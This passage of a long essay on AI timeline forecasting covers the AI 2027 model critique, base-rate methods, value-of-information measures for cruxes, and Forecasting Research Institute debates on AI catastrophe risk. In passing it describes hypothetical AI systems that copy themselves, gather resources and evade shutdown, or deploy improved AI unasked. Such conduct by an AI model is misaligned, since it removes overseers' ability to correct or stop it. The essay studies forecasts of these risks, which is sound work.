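Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared, and he and Kokotajlo later paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, though they disagreed with most of his criticisms. In AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, they argue that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that vibes plus a model are better than vibes alone. But they report that fixing the problems raised by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median forecast for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 in the simpler version of the model with Lifland's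 inputs.

That is a delay of 27 months, as large as many disagreements that people call fundamental, and it came from reading 300 lines of code. Nobody can make such a correction when a forecaster only announces a date. Outsiders can also change an input in published code and rerun it. *The practical value of flawed models*, a defence of using such models by a reader who admired the critique, mentions that its author had already set the chance of superexponential growth to almost zero in a private run.

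Whether the two sides came closer together is harder to judge. titotal corrected some of his own claims but refused to offer a rival model or date, arguing that it would be just as shaky. His position is consistent, but without a second forecast we can't measure how far apart the two sides are. He advised people to make plans that work under extreme uncertainty, though such plans, like Ord's, still depend on how likely an early arrival is. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz traces much of the dispute to disagreement over how closely a model must match past data before anyone relies on it. He thinks titotal sometimes demanded too close a match.

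The forecasters have kept changing their dates since. Zvi notes that Kokotajlo had shifted his median from 2027 to 2028 because of events after publication. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project brought Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount, partly because of a newer version of METR's measurements. The group's August update shortened the timelines slightly again.

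### A joint statement by two camps

In the same month as *AI 2027*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that AI will spread through the economy gradually, like electricity or the internet. Later in 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement they wrote with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027*. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, brought the group together and wrote the first draft.

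The statement concerns "strong AGI", an AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans at almost everything, but faster and more cheaply. Both camps agreed that until strong AGI exists, AI will behave like a normal technology, with people moving to other tasks as machines take over some of them. They also agreed that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. They thought AI could match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and might still fail to book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. None of them expected strong AGI before 2029, though the *AI 2027* camp only barely agreed.

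Narayanan and Kapoor disagreed with *AI 2027* about how well benchmark results indicate an AI's usefulness. They expect that people will still outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They think building strong AGI would require long experience of the real world, which companies cannot speed up by improving their software. *AI 2027* accepts that benchmarks exaggerate usefulness, but by less than Narayanan and Kapoor think, and it treats some tests of AI research skills as important evidence that AI will soon automate that research. It predicts that the other obstacles will then be overcome quickly.

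Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini had attended a two-day workshop in July 2025, where the participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. This agreement is encouraging for people who have to make policy now, and the statement goes on to endorse audits, transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers. But it also makes it harder to tell which camp is right. If both camps expect AI to pass the benchmarks by 2028, then its doing so will have a likelihood ratio of 1, as defined in the previous section, and will favour neither camp.

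The statement records some changes in forecasts that the discussion apparently did not cause. When *AI 2027* came out, the median forecasts of Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By the time of the statement they were 2030, 2035 and 2033, and the three attributed the changes to events and to improvements in their model. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no dates because they regard strong AGI as too far off to foresee, but they wrote that its arrival within a decade would mean their view had failed.

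### Starting from past cases

An outside view starts from a base rate, the share of similar cases in which the event happened, rather than from arguments about transfer learning or the shape of a curve. Transformative AI has never arrived, so that share is zero, but how long people have tried without success is still evidence about their chances. If they had been trying for 1,000 years, success next year would be less likely than if they had started last spring.

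The "semi-informative priors" method turns this idea into probabilities. In his 2021 summary, *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists the inputs: how long people have been trying to build transformative AI, how many researchers and how much computing power they have used, and their lack of success so far. The central estimates were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

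A simplified version shows how such a calculation works. Treat each year as one attempt, and suppose that a forecaster in 1956, when the field began, would have given the first year a chance of 1 in *k*. After *n* years without success, the chance of success within the next *m* years is

P = m / (n + m + k − 1)

The years from 1956 to 2026 count as 70 failures. With *k* = 2, Laplace's classic rule, the chance of success by 2060 is 34/105, or 32%. But *k* = 2 implies that researchers in 1956 had an even chance of succeeding within a year. If *k* is 300, the chance by 2060 falls to 34/403, or 8%. We can't determine the right *k* from 70 years of failure, so the forecaster has to choose it by comparing AI with other ambitious research projects.

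The estimate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Suppose the field puts as much effort into the next ten years as into the previous 70. With *k* = 300, the chance of success in that decade is under 3% if each calendar year counts as one attempt, but 16% if attempts are measured by effort, which makes the decade worth 70. Karnofsky similarly concluded from the full report that an early arrival should not be a great surprise, because the history of AI is short and investment is growing quickly.

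He set these estimates beside others. Their definitions differ slightly, and the numbers predate the recent surge in AI.

| Method | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Cost of training a model as large as a human brain | over 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Karnofsky's overall view | over 10% | about 50% | about 67% |

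Karnofsky used semi-informative priors mainly to decide how strong the other evidence had to be. Someone who starts with a probability of 13% for 2060 and ends at 50% has multiplied the odds by almost seven. That shift requires strong evidence from a model, but less than many sceptics imply when they call the whole idea extraordinary.

### Which past cases count

Outside views can disagree as much as models do. Another one in Karnofsky's summary extrapolates from the long-run history of world economic growth. Growth has sped up over the centuries, and if the pattern holds, it will exceed 30% a year sometime between 2043 and 2065. Semi-informative priors give a 13% chance of transformative AI by 2060. Both methods rely on history, but semi-informative priors treat AI as a research project that has failed so far, while the growth projection treats it as the next stage of an acceleration that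 has lasted for millennia.

People on each side tend to choose the past cases that support their view. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change how people worked. People who expect rapid change prefer to compare it to the industrial revolution. Sceptics often bring up the early AI researchers who promised thinking machines within a generation. Karnofsky cites a review of those forecasts, which concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that later accounts commonly exaggerate it. Erdil and Barnett, who had similar interests and later worked in the same office, both took outside views too, but Erdil's estimate was 200 years and Barnett's was the late 21st century.

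Erdil compared this kind of selection to tossing a coin 1,000 times. Someone who wants to show that the coin favours heads can list about 500 genuine examples, and so can an opponent who says it favours tails. An honest search would start with the cases that look worst for one's own theory, but Erdil complained that people hardly ever do this.

Kokotajlo has proposed that people stop using the term "outside view" and name their evidence instead. The term has come to cover trends, analogies, expert opinion and general suspicion of strange claims, as well as base rates. Studies found that reference classes helped forecasters with ordinary questions, and he objects when people use those results to support loose analogies. Instead of saying that "the outside view" favours long timelines, someone would have to say, for example, that factories needed decades to exploit electric motors because owners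 had to redesign their buildings, and that offices will need similar changes before they can exploit AI. Others could then dispute those claims. The proposal lets people see which comparison someone has chosen, much as writing down a model lets them see its inputs, but it doesn't tell them which comparison is best.

### How far to trust a detailed model

A common objection to inside views is that long arguments are fragile. This is true when every step is necessary. If a forecast depends on ten steps and each is 90% likely given the ones before, the chance that all ten hold is only 35%. But AI companies that fail to automate research in one way can try another, and some steps in a timeline model only add delay. In the more complex version of the *AI 2027* model, for instance, a harder obstacle delayed the superhuman coder by some months but didn't rule it out.

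Vivid detail creates a different problem, because it makes a story more convincing but less likely to be true. A scenario that names the month and the company can be wrong in more ways than one that says "some time this decade". Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website within weeks, which titotal attributed to its combination of a gripping story and a serious-looking appendix. Lifland accepts that detail makes a scenario less probable, but in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on an AI safety podcast, he argues that it is still worth having because it gives people specific hypotheses to examine. He seems right, as long as readers treat the story as a list of things to check and not as the forecast itself.

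Erdil and Barnett ended their conversation by arguing for simple models. When nobody can run experiments and many things might matter, they said, there is too little evidence to estimate a complicated theory, even if the truth is complicated. Their example was AlphaGo Zero, the program that mastered Go in 2017. Erdil attributed most of its success to the enormous amount of computation behind it, though people praised its design as ingenious. titotal likewise preferred METR's plain exponential to a curve with six or more adjustable inputs.

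The usual reply is that simple forecasts also contain models, just shorter ones. Counting calendar years assumes that AI researchers were as likely to succeed in 1960 as in 2026. Counting computation assumes that too little computation held them back. Even the plain exponential assumes that past growth will continue and that METR's tasks measure the skills that matter, as titotal acknowledged. Erdil saw no trend in agency that he could extrapolate, so he relied on the amount of computation that evolution might have used to produce human abilities. This treats evolution as a past case, but it is evidence about AI only if engineers search for solutions in a comparable way.

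A base rate can provide a starting point, and a detailed model can be evidence for moving away from it. How far to move depends on how easily the model could have produced a different result. Forecasters who can choose many of their inputs might produce an early date 90% of the time if AI is near and 60% of the time if it is not. Their early date would then multiply the odds by only 1.5, which raises a prior of 13% to 18%. If they had instead fixed their inputs in advance from independent measurements, the 60% might fall to 15%. The same early date would then multiply the odds by six and raise the forecast to 47%.

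## Finding questions that resolve soon and would change minds

Erdil's password puzzle could not settle his argument with Barnett because the result Erdil expected was consistent with both views. A better question, called a crux, would have an answer within a few years, and that answer would change at least one of their minds. To test whether a question is a crux, both sides state how likely they think each answer is and what they would believe about the distant event if that answer came true.

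Suppose Anna and Ben disagree about whether transformative AI will arrive by 2040. They choose "Will an AI be able to complete month-long software projects by the end of 2028?" as a possible crux.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 60% | 10% |
| The crux comes out yes | 50% | 10% |
| Transformative AI by 2040, if yes | 80% | 46% |
| Transformative AI by 2040, if no | 40% | 6% |

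In each column, the person's forecasts after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely they think each answer is, must average to their present forecast. For Anna, 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%, and for Ben, 0.1 × 46% + 0.9 × 6% = 10%. If Anna's average were 50%, she would be expecting her own forecast to fall, and she should lower it now.

The check also limits how much people can say an answer would change their forecasts. If Ben's forecast is 10%, he can't give the crux a 20% chance of resolving yes and say that a yes would take him to 70%, because 20% of 70% is already 14%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues point out in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that, for the same reason, someone who gives an event a 0.1% chance can't see more than a 10% chance of their forecast later rising above 1%. So a firm sceptic who says that hardly any near-term question is likely to change his mind may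 be reasoning consistently.

Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute used two measures of how good a crux is in a long exchange between people who were worried about AI and people who were not. The long-term question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a near-permanent collapse. The measures work equally well for disagreements about timelines.

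### How far an answer would move one person

The value of information is the amount a person expects to learn about the distant event from the answer to the crux. It combines how far each answer would move her with how likely she thinks that answer is. Rosenberg and colleagues measure a move from an old probability *q* to a new one *p* as

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the improvement in logarithmic score that someone who now believes *p* expects from reporting *p* instead of *q*. Their logarithms are to base 10. If *U* is the distant event and *C* is a yes on the crux, then

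VOI = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

The most anyone could learn is whether *U* itself will happen, so they also express the result as a share of that maximum. To show what a good question looked like in their study, they describe two imaginary forecasters. Suppose that both are considering the same crux:

| | Concerned forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 25% | 1% |
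| The crux comes out yes | 20% | 20% |
| Catastrophe, if yes | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Catastrophe, if no | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Value of information | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Share of the maximum | 5% | 9% |

The sceptic learns less in absolute terms because he is less uncertain to begin with. For at least half of the participants in each group, the best question for them was worth about 5% to 10% as much as consulting an infallible oracle.

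A dramatic event can have little value of information if forecasters think it is very unlikely. The median sceptic would have raised their forecast from 0.1% to 1.3% after two AI disasters, the second much larger than the first, but gave them only a 0.25% chance of happening by 2030. Other events were likely enough but would have had little effect on forecasts. For example, the median member of each group would not have changed their forecast at all if US economic growth averaged 4% or more from 2023 to 2030. Some participants remarked that growth had exceeded 4% in the late 1990s without AI.

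For both the sceptics and the concerned group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics wanted to know whether superforecasters would become more worried, and the concerned group wanted to know whether well-known alignment researchers would become less worried. Such a change would be informative because the experts would presumably have seen new evidence, but these questions don't identify that evidence. Nobody will change their mind if the experts are also waiting for each other to do so.

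### How far it would close the gap

Resolving the crux in the last table would not, on average, bring the two forecasters closer together. They would be less than 3 points apart after a yes, but both give that only a 20% chance, and they would be 29.3 points apart after a no. The expected gap is 0.2 × 2.83 + 0.8 × 29.29 = 24 points, the same as before the question resolves.

This is no accident. Let *a* and *b* be the two present forecasts, with the subscript 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and let both people give the crux the same probability *c*. The check from earlier says that

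a = c a₁ + (1 − c) a₀

b = c b₁ + (1 − c) b₀

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

a − b = c (a₁ − b₁) + (1 − c) (a₀ − b₀)

If the concerned forecaster stays above the sceptic after either answer, the right-hand side is the expected gap, so the expected gap equals the present gap. If they swapped places after one answer, one bracket would be negative. The gap is the absolute value of that bracket, so the expected gap would be larger than the present one. A crux whose probability both sides agree on therefore cannot narrow the expected gap, however much each side learns from it.

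Anna and Ben did better with their question about software projects. They started 50 points apart and will be 34 points apart after either answer, because much of their disagreement about 2040 came from their disagreement about 2028.

When two people give a crux different probabilities, an expected gap requires some compromise between them. Rosenberg and colleagues take the geometric mean of the two odds. Anna's odds are 1 and Ben's are 1/9, so the compromise is 1/3, or a probability of 25%. If *q* is the compromise probability and nobody swaps places, the expected gap is

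(a − b) + (q − c_A)(a₁ − a₀) − (q − c_B)(b₁ − b₀)

For Anna and Ben this is 50 − 10 − 6 = 34. Both corrections vanish if they agree about the crux.

The value of discrimination is the amount by which a crux is expected to reduce disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues measure the disagreement itself as D(a, b) + D(b, a), which simplifies to the gap in probability times the gap in log odds:

J(a, b) = (a − b) × log(odds of a / odds of b)

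VOD = J(a, b) − q J(a₁, b₁) − (1 − q) J(a₀, b₀)

A positive value means that the crux should bring the two forecasts closer together. On this measure, too, a crux whose probability both sides agree on can never score above zero. The illustrative crux scores −0.11, because a "no" would make one forecast 72 times the other, up from 25 times now.

The strongest crux in the study was whether METR or a similar group would find, by the end of 2030, that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild. A participant with the pseudonym Yael gave catastrophe a 22.9% chance and this finding a 31.5% chance, while another, with the pseudonym Blake, gave them 0.2% and 15%. If a group did find this, Yael's estimate of catastrophe would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would hardly change, so they would be further apart. If no group did, Yael's would fall to 19.4%.

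With the compromise probability of 22%, the expected gap falls from 22.7 points to 21.7. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.5, apparently because they applied the 5.35% reduction in *J* to the gap in points.) The gap narrows only because Yael would become less worried if nothing alarming happened. Using her own probabilities, she expects the gap to stay at 22.7 points, but Blake expects it to fall to 20.9 because he thinks she is too confident that METR will find something.

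A disputed crux can also push people apart. Another participant, Riley, gave catastrophe a 30% chance, but would have dropped to 15% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates by 2030. Riley gave that a 20% chance. Claire, who put catastrophe at 0.0000001%, gave it only a 1% chance and would not have moved either way. At the compromise probability of about 5%, the good news probably won't come, and Riley's estimate would rise without it, so the expected gap grows from 30 points to almost 33. A crux usually closes a gap only if the more worried person thinks the alarming answer is more likely than the other person does.

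The best crux in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues closed only about 5% of the gap for a typical pair, but a single question could close much more. In one of their own examples, two people at 1% and 40% agree almost completely on what explosive economic growth by 2030 would mean, and disagree only about whether it will happen. Learning the answer would bring them within a point of each other. The researchers suggest that no single question could do much for people this far apart, since they would otherwise already disagree less, but their example shows that this doesn't follow. They just didn't find a question like that in the study.

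### Conditional trees

Asking about each crux separately doesn't show how the answers are related. If one discovery nearly always follows another, seeing both provides almost no more evidence than seeing the first. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask about combinations, so nobody can add up their cruxes to see how much of the dispute will be resolved by 2030.

A conditional tree puts the questions in order. An expert gives a probability for an early event, then for a later event given each outcome of the first, and so on until every branch ends in a forecast of the distant event. Multiplying the probabilities along each branch and adding up the results should equal the expert's present forecast, as in the check above. Size is a problem because six yes-or-no questions already make 64 branches.

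*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes its trees as simplified Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how some events change the probability of others. The Forecasting Research Institute developed the method between May 2022 and October 2023 with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters. The long-term question in that work was whether AI would reduce the human population to fewer than 5,000 before 2100.

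The study identified four near-term questions as the most informative about that outcome, and the Institute opened them to the public in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024). For each question, visitors can forecast the answer and then forecast the distant event twice, once assuming the answer is yes and once assuming it is no. Readers can therefore see whether two forecasters disagree about what will happen soon or about how it would affect the odds of the distant event.

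The ranking still depends on what people expect to learn. It can't show that the four questions predict extinction, because the outcome may not be known until 2100. The questions are more immediately useful for planning. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* recommends a similar approach, taken from Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, in which planners imagine several futures and then write clusters of questions that give early signs of which one is coming.

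### Three forecasters and their milestones

In their 2023 dialogue, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil tried a less formal version of this on timelines. Their median forecasts for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs were 13, 4 and 40 years away. Kokotajlo sketched a route to superintelligence by the third quarter of 2026 and asked what probability each of them would give to AGI by 2027 if events followed that route.

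| What has happened | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (November 2023) | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a model better than GPT-4 that can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Mid-2024: a popular general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: a larger model that plays some games decently on the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Mid-2025: millions treat AI as a co-worker, and AI researchers work twice as fast | 90% | 75% | 30% |
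| Early 2026: AI does nearly all the research at its own company | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| Mid-2026: superintelligence | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Every milestone would have raised all three forecasts or left them unchanged. Yet the gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil would have grown from 44 points at the start to 60 in mid-2025. They would have converged only when AI was doing nearly all the research, when little would have been left to forecast.

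Even that convergence depended on the wording. Erdil had assumed that an AI doing "all the work by itself" could run most of an AI company. When Cotra questioned this, Erdil said he might not change his mind at all if the AI automated the research but could not take over the company's other tasks.

The three did not say how likely they thought the milestones were, so nobody can work out how far a missed one should move them. The check does put an upper limit on those probabilities. Kokotajlo started at 50% and would have moved to 95% after AI took over the research, so he can't have given that milestone more than a 53% chance. The limit is 23% for Cotra and 6% for Erdil.

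By early 2026, AI had not taken over nearly all the research at its own company, and superintelligence had not arrived by the third quarter. In August, Kokotajlo's group was still forecasting the automated coder, a less demanding milestone. The two misses probably count most against Kokotajlo, although he later said the route was a thought experiment running about a year ahead of his median. The milestones for 2024 and 2025 are harder to judge. A commenter in early 2025 thought AI progress in 2024 had been somewhat slower than the route suggested. Coding agents have since spread among programmers, but the three never said how many users or how much reliability would be enough.

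Erdil's expectations were wrong in the opposite direction. In 2023 he thought AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years, but Google DeepMind announced a gold-medal score in July 2025. Revenue also exceeded his ten-year forecast. In August 2026 a Business Times article, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, reported that OpenAI's recent sales alone, scaled up to a full year, had passed $40 billion.

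When Erdil cut his timeline to 30 years, before the medal, he acknowledged that mathematics and revenue were progressing two or three times as fast as he had expected. But agency and coherence over long tasks were still roughly on trend, so he did not shorten his timeline by the same factor. This distinction is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if he had said in 2023 how much each development should count.

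He did commit to moving substantially towards shorter timelines if an AI trained on platform and adventure games learned to play a first-person shooter decently within about an hour. The result of this test would also depend on how similar the training games were to the shooter, and the three did not set a limit on that similarity.

Cotra's revision was more closely tied to her earlier expectations. In late 2023 and early 2024, she helped fund tests of AI agents and expected AI to master them in two to three years. By early 2025, AI seemed likely to need only half as long. She shortened her timeline to about seven years, roughly midway between her original view and Kokotajlo's on a logarithmic scale.

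She would have fully adopted Kokotajlo's view if AI assistants had also begun to book flights and do her shopping, as she had expected. Kokotajlo had never expected useful assistants until a year or two before superintelligence, so he learned little about 2027 from their absence in 2024. The two agreed on what had happened but disagreed about what they should have expected to see if timelines were short.

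### When the answer arrives

Even when a question is carefully worded, people picture different versions of the same event. If a question asks whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried forecaster may imagine one that governments struggle to stop, while a sceptic imagines a contrived laboratory result that technically qualifies. Their conditional forecasts then differ widely, even though they might react the same way to any particular case. One sceptic objected to the METR question because an AI might have all three abilities "but only barely".

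Forecasters can also agree on which event to watch but disagree about what it would mean, and the median forecast hides that disagreement. Some of the concerned participants thought a finding by METR would mean danger was closer. Others said it would reassure them, because the evaluators would have caught the problem in time.

A conditional forecast gives the chance of an outcome if some event happens, which is easy to mistake for a claim that the event would cause the outcome. Someone might expect AI regulation to reduce risk and still give a higher chance of catastrophe if a strict law passes, because governments would probably pass it only after something alarming had happened. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants answered this way, so a campaigner can't use the results to decide which laws would help.

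People may not update as they promised, even when a question resolves clearly. They can find reasons to discount a result they dislike, which is part of Barnett's complaint about sceptics who propose tests that AI later passes. But they can also have good reasons to update differently. In 2023 Cotra said what she would think if she learned that a certain milestone had been reached. By the time it is reached, she will also know how the AI did it, what it still can't do and what else has happened since. This extra evidence may justify a different update, and an outsider will find it hard to tell a good reason from an excuse.

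Kokotajlo has since repeated the milestone exercise several times. Participants told him that writing out their own most likely scenario was more useful than the discussion. One commenter liked the exercise but was unsure how much anyone had changed their mind. The larger test will come in 2030, when most of the questions in Rosenberg and colleagues' study resolve and the participants can compare their new forecasts with the ones they said they would make.

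## What happened when opposing groups argued for months

Rosenberg and colleagues collected their cruxes during a larger experiment on whether people who disagree about AI can persuade each other, given enough time, pay and supervision. The year before, a much bigger group had argued about the same subject for four months and barely changed its views. Both projects were about the risk of an AI catastrophe rather than when transformative AI will arrive, so they bear on timelines only indirectly. But the researchers recorded forecasts before and after the arguments, which people who debate timelines in public seldom do.

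### The 2022 tournament

Ordinary forecasting tournaments reward accurate forecasts. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued that this works badly for threats to human survival, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, also gave participants an incentive to share persuasive arguments. According to Hadshar, who wrote up some of the results with the Institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. Some of the experts were well-published AI researchers, and others studied biology or worked on existential risk at think tanks.

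*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither the experts nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe, which need not kill everyone, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Experts were also more worried than superforecasters about nuclear weapons and biological risks, but the difference was much larger for AI. Yet the two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

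Critics thought the tournament was a poor test of persuasion. Damien Laird, a participant, said his team wrote fewer comments and messages as the months passed. Peter McCluskey, another participant, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted he had been unprepared to explain why he thought AI was underhyped, because he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people believed the opposite. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, and that a couple of months was too short to absorb them while working on a dozen other questions. If these critics were right, people in a smaller group with better advocates and only one topic should have changed their views more.

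### Eight weeks of argument in 2023

In April and May 2023, the Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents show that they can describe each other's views fairly, then agree in advance which evidence would move each side. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The researchers expected the 11 concerned participants to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. They were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and were recruited through a search that began with names from staff at Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the study.

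Participants earned an hourly wage for up to ten hours a week. The sceptics began by reading Karnofsky's essays on why this could be the most important century, and most of them attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators led about 35 of these calls. They also monitored a private forum and intervened a few times when an exchange turned combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

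This is how their forecasts of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 changed:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Sceptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from about 25 percentage points to 20. This overstates the debate's effect, because a sceptic at 0.1% can double their forecast without noticeably closing the gap. Log odds give more weight to changes in small probabilities. On that scale, the sceptics' median moved 3% of the way towards the concerned group's starting point, and the concerned group's median moved 5% of the way towards the sceptics'. If each had moved halfway, they would have met at just under 2%. The sceptics' mean moved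 away from the concerned group's.

Much of the small change in forecasts seems to have come from the news. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, a fifth now thought an AI takeover without an existential catastrophe was more likely than before, and the sixth gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. The study had no comparison group that followed the news that spring without arguing, so nobody can tell how much the arguments contributed, and it may have been close to nothing.

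### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lasting disagreement. The first was that the participants were the wrong people, did not engage for long enough or misunderstood each other. Critics had said the same of the tournament.

At the end of the project, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants wrote that killing every human is hard, that many things would have to go wrong, and that the arguments for danger lack empirical support, which was much the same list the sceptics gave for their own side. The sceptics also described the opposing case fairly, including instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would seek resources and resist being shut down because both would help it achieve that goal. One sceptic imitated the other side's tone too,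 complaining of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness".

The lists differed in one respect. Sceptics were much more likely to cite the need for caution about extreme dangers, even unlikely ones, as a strong argument for concern. That argument justifies acting on a small probability without raising it, so a sceptic could accept it completely and still forecast 0.1%. Several sceptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high.

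This is fairly good evidence against simple misunderstanding, but the test was easy. Someone can list an opponent's three main arguments without knowing how the opponent would answer an objection. In a harder test, judges would try to guess which side had written each summary. Some participants did complain that the other group misunderstood them or had its facts wrong. Three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics, and one sceptic was dissatisfied with the concerned group.

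### What they expected by 2030

The groups' forecasts of the danger mostly didn't converge when both assumed that the same event had happened. This suggests that their disagreement about the danger didn't come mainly from different expectations about the next few years. The table gives each group's median answers for some of the events, all but the last with a deadline of 2030.

| Event | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Catastrophe if it happens: concerned | Catastrophe if it happens: sceptics |
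|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| An AI writes better AI-writing software and deploys it, both unasked | 10% | 2% | 30% | 0.21% |
| The US requires tests before an AI's release | 80% | 10% | 21% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% |
| Experts agree on an in-principle solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.10% |
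| World economy grows over 15% in one year before 2070 | 43% | 2% | 26% | 0.50% |

The groups disagreed sharply about most of these events, but they disagreed even more about what the events would mean. Only a solution to alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend, would bring them within two points of each other. Both groups thought such a solution unlikely, and experts chosen by the concerned side would decide whether alignment had been solved. The best crux, the evaluators' finding in the first row, would close only about 5% of the gap for a typical pair.

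These conditional forecasts are shaky, however. Participants answered the question about two AI disasters of increasing size twice. The first time, after about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the chance of existential catastrophe in that case at 37%, well above their usual forecast. The second time, after about an hour, the median was 17%, well below the usual forecast. Individual answers the second time ranged from 6% to 90%.

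Participants were also poor at predicting what would change their minds. Most of the concerned participants said that particular AI policies would not affect their forecasts much, but three lowered their forecasts during the project because policymakers had begun to pay attention. Short-term expectations may therefore explain more of the dispute than these answers suggest, though there is no positive evidence that they do.

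### After 2030

The groups nearly agreed on the chance that "powerful AI" will exist by 2100. The median sceptic put it at 90% and the median concerned participant at 88%. Rosenberg and colleagues defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, with a panel of economists to judge whether it exists.

But when the researchers asked by what year AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the median answer was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics said never.

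The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. Even if AI can do 95% of cognitive work, the remaining tasks may be important and hard to automate, as they have been for self-driving cars. Machines may take much longer to master physical work, and it is hard to gain power over material things without it. Societies may also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely or be driven extinct by it, against 4% for the median concerned participant. Some sceptics expected humans and AI to merge gradually, so that there would be no clear date for a handover.

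Some of this spread could come from ambiguity in the question. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study asked whether humans would still count as the main force if they followed the advice of AIs that truly served their interests, or if they slowly enhanced themselves until they became artificial. People who agree about how capable AI will be in 2100 could still answer these questions differently. The commenter preferred to ask about capability directly, for example when AI will be as far ahead of present-day humans as humans are ahead of field mice.

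The groups also disagreed less when the researchers widened the list of bad outcomes caused by AI and extended the period to a thousand years. The list included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
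| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

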